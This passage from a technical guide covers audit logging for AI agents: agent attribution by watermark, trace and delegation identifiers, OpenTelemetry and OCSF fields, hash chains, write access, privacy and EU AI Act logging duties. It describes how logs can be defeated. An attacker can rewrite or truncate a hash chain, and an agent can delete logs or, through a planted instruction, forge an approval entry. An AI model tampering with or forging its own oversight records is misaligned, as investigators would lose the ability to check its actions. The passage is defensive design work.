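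The third experiment by Nian and colleagues tested what an auditor can recover once such information is gone. Their method uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so someone with the key can tell which agent wrote each part of a shared text. In groups of four to six agents, it identified the right agent for 82–87% of tokens. In a harsher test with every agent identifier removed, it scored 21.5–24.5% at identifying agents, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method shows who wrote a passage but not who sent it, and the team has not tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the bias.

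Many outside services do not log a trace identifier that the customer supplies. For those services, the harness should save the number that the service returns, such as the mail service's message number, so that the analyst can find the service's own entry. Programs can also copy an identifier or leave it out, so an event without one may still come from an agent, as with AWS's markers. On the laptop, kernel labels like AgentLoupe's can fill some of these gaps.

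A trace may also contain every call and still not show which actions were taken under a particular delegation of authority, as Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. They propose passing a delegation identifier along with the trace identifier, and never letting a delegated permission exceed the one it came from. If Lena lets the assistant read only renewal accounts, any agent it calls for help gets that access or less. The proposal is sensible, but the paper reports no tests of it.

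### OpenTelemetry and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

Records from different products are much easier to join if they use the same field names. Two open standards partly meet this need. OpenTelemetry, the format that Claude Cowork uses for its telemetry, describes software's work as spans, each representing one operation with a start, an end and usually a link to its parent span. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines common fields for security events, so that a SIEM can search logs from many vendors in the same way.

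OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished, so field names can change between versions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions into a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Separate conventions cover passing trace identifiers between MCP clients and servers, but each product still has to implement them.

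OCSF is further along. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 came out on 16 March 2026 with an "AI operation" profile, a set of extra fields for existing event types. In lmodel's *Class* entries, which republish the schema, the profile adds only two objects to records of API calls, database activity and processes, one for the model and one for the context of the message. Tenzir, which documents the schema for users of its data software, lists nine fields in the message context, mainly for the session, the role (such as user, tool or agent), the application and token counts.

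The table compares the fields from Lena's email with OCSF and with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as of April 2026.

| Field | OpenTelemetry, when a program invokes an agent | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | No dedicated field | The "actor", unless the agent takes that place |
| Agent and model version | Agent version and model name required if available | Model name and provider required, model version recommended; no agent version in the AI profile |
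| Chain of authority | No dedicated field | An "invoked by" field, but no chain in the AI profile |
| Tool call and arguments | An operation for running tools; message content is opt-in | The API operation; no field for arguments in the AI profile |
| Data read beforehand | A data source identifier, if applicable | Separate database events |
| Policy version and verdict | No dedicated field | Decision recommended, policy optional |
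| Approval | No dedicated field | None in the AI profile |
| Confirmed effect | An error type if the operation fails | Status and response code |
| Parent action | Part of the span format | Optional |
| Time | Start and end of each span | Start time required for each span |

Both standards describe operations much better than they record permission. This is understandable for OpenTelemetry, since developers mainly use it to find faults and slow requests. OCSF has a field for decisions because security products have long logged whether they allowed or denied an action.

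Optional fields are a particular problem for audits. OpenTelemetry requires only the operation and the provider for every agent invocation. If the application supplies nothing else, an entry with just "invoke_agent" and "openai" meets the standard. Nian and colleagues' result implies that an approval rule could not be checked on a log of such entries, however many there were.

OCSF's "actor" field has a different weakness, because lmodel defines it as the user, role, application, service or process that "initiated or performed" an activity, and with agents these are often different parties. For example, Lena initiated the email, but the assistant sent it. If one product records Lena as the actor and another records the assistant, a search for everything Lena started will miss some events.

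*AOS tracing with OCSF*, published by the security nonprofit OWASP, gives sample events in which the agent is the actor and no field identifies the person who made the request. The samples put the tool's arguments, the agent's version, the model and the step under "unmapped", OCSF's place for data that has no standard field. They give the schema version as 1.0.0, so they may predate the AI profile. Unmapped data is still searchable, but each vendor can arrange it differently. If one product writes "approver" and another writes "approved_by", a rule that searches only for "approver" will miss every approval from the second product.

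AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together. Until they agree on more fields, a company can add its own fields for the requester, delegation and approval. It should use the same field names in every product that allows this, and translate the field names from other products before their records reach the SIEM.

### Hash chains

The right fields are of little use if someone can change them later without leaving a sign. A hash chain exposes such changes by making each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the log software calculates

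hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a log contains three entries, "read", "write" and "email", and somebody later removes the outside address from the email entry. A checker recalculates the third hash, h₃, and gets a different value from the stored one. Changing the first entry would change all three hashes.

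The chain alone does not stop someone who can rewrite the whole file. Because H is public, they can edit the first entry and recalculate every later hash. Deleting the last few entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. To expose both, the company can regularly copy the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system, or have a separate service sign them. Changes to entries added since the last copy or signature can still go undetected.

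Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. The order is reasonable, but the implementation matters more than the level. A hash chain in a file that anyone can rewrite is weaker than append-only storage on a well-protected server, and a signature gives little protection if an attacker can get the signing key. A company also can't repair an unprotected log by signing it after an incident, because the signature can only reveal changes made after signing.

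A hash chain also does not reveal events that nobody recorded, because the formula covers only the entries e₁ to eₙ. If the assistant uploads a file to an outside site and the company does not log uploads, the chain for that run will still pass every check.

A company needs other evidence that nothing is missing. It can use the arrangement that Rhodes and Kang describe, in which no effect can happen until the recorder has issued a receipt, or it can compare its record with an independent log. If the mail service counts 52 messages from the assistant's account in a day and the company's record has 51, the record is missing at least one. This comparison takes little effort, but it works only for effects that another system also records.

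### Who may write to the log

An agent with full write access to the log store could edit its own record, and it could do damage even without bad intentions. A coding agent told to free disk space might delete a folder of old logs, and an attacker could plant an instruction to do the same.

Append-only access is not safe enough either, because the agent could add false entries. A planted instruction might lead it to write that Lena's manager had approved an email. The hash chain would then protect the false entry just as it protects the true ones. An investigator who trusted that entry would reach the wrong verdict on the approval rule, which is worse than reaching no verdict.

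Each entry should therefore come from a component that handles the event directly and that the agent does not control. The approval system should record approvals, the gate should record verdicts, and the mail service should confirm messages. The signing key should be on a machine that the agent cannot access. A harness log on a laptop does not meet this standard until a copy has left the laptop.

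The record may include the agent's own explanation, as long as readers know where it came from. OWASP's sample events have a "reasoning" field with the text "User requested customer information". If the model wrote this text, the field records what the model output and is not evidence that a user made the request.

### Volume, personal data and retention

Full records can take up a lot of space, especially if the company stores every prompt as the harness sends it. Each prompt contains the whole conversation so far. If each of n steps adds s kilobytes, storing all the prompts takes

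s × n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes. With 200 steps of 4 KB each, that is about 80 MB per session, although the conversation contains only 0.8 MB of text. A company with 1,000 such sessions a day would store 80 GB a day instead of 0.8 GB. It can avoid nearly all of this by storing each piece of text once and listing the hashes of the pieces that made up each prompt.

Personal data is harder to deal with. Prompts and tool results may contain customers' details, employees' private questions and sometimes passwords. A store of all this is an attractive target and, as Chan and colleagues warned, can amount to a log of each employee's work. The simplest protection is to store references instead of copies. An analyst investigating Lena's email may need to know which 38 records the assistant read, but can look up their contents in the customer database if necessary. However, if someone has edited a record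 since the agent read it, the reference may no longer lead to the instruction that steered the agent.

Replacing personal data with its hash may not hide it, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. A keyed hash also takes a key as input, which prevents this search as long as the key stays secret.

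Deletion creates a further conflict, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. A company may have to delete a customer's data under privacy law while keeping the rest of the log verifiable. It can do both if it stores the text outside the chain. For a text c, the log software picks a random value r and puts only

d = H(r ‖ c)

in the chained entry. As long as the company keeps c and r, an auditor can check that the text is the original. After the company deletes both, the chain still passes its checks, and nobody can find c by hashing likely guesses, because they do not know r. Nian and colleagues mention commitments of this kind as a possible solution, but they do not show which methods protect privacy and still leave enough detail for an audit. Whether d still counts as personal data is a question for lawyers.

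A company can also keep some parts of the record longer than others. It might keep the text of prompts and emails for 30 days and the other fields for a year. If somebody reports a leak after three months, the analyst can still find out who made the request, which agent acted, what data it read, who received the email and whether anyone approved it. But they can no longer replay the run or check whether the text contained personal data. A company whose investigations often begin late should keep the text for longer, at least for agents that handle sensitive data.

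### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market, and by the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only summarises sales accounts would normally not be high-risk.

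Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log to serve the law's purposes. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deleting everything after 30 days would therefore normally be too soon for a high-risk agent.

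The 2024 text of the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Companies should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.
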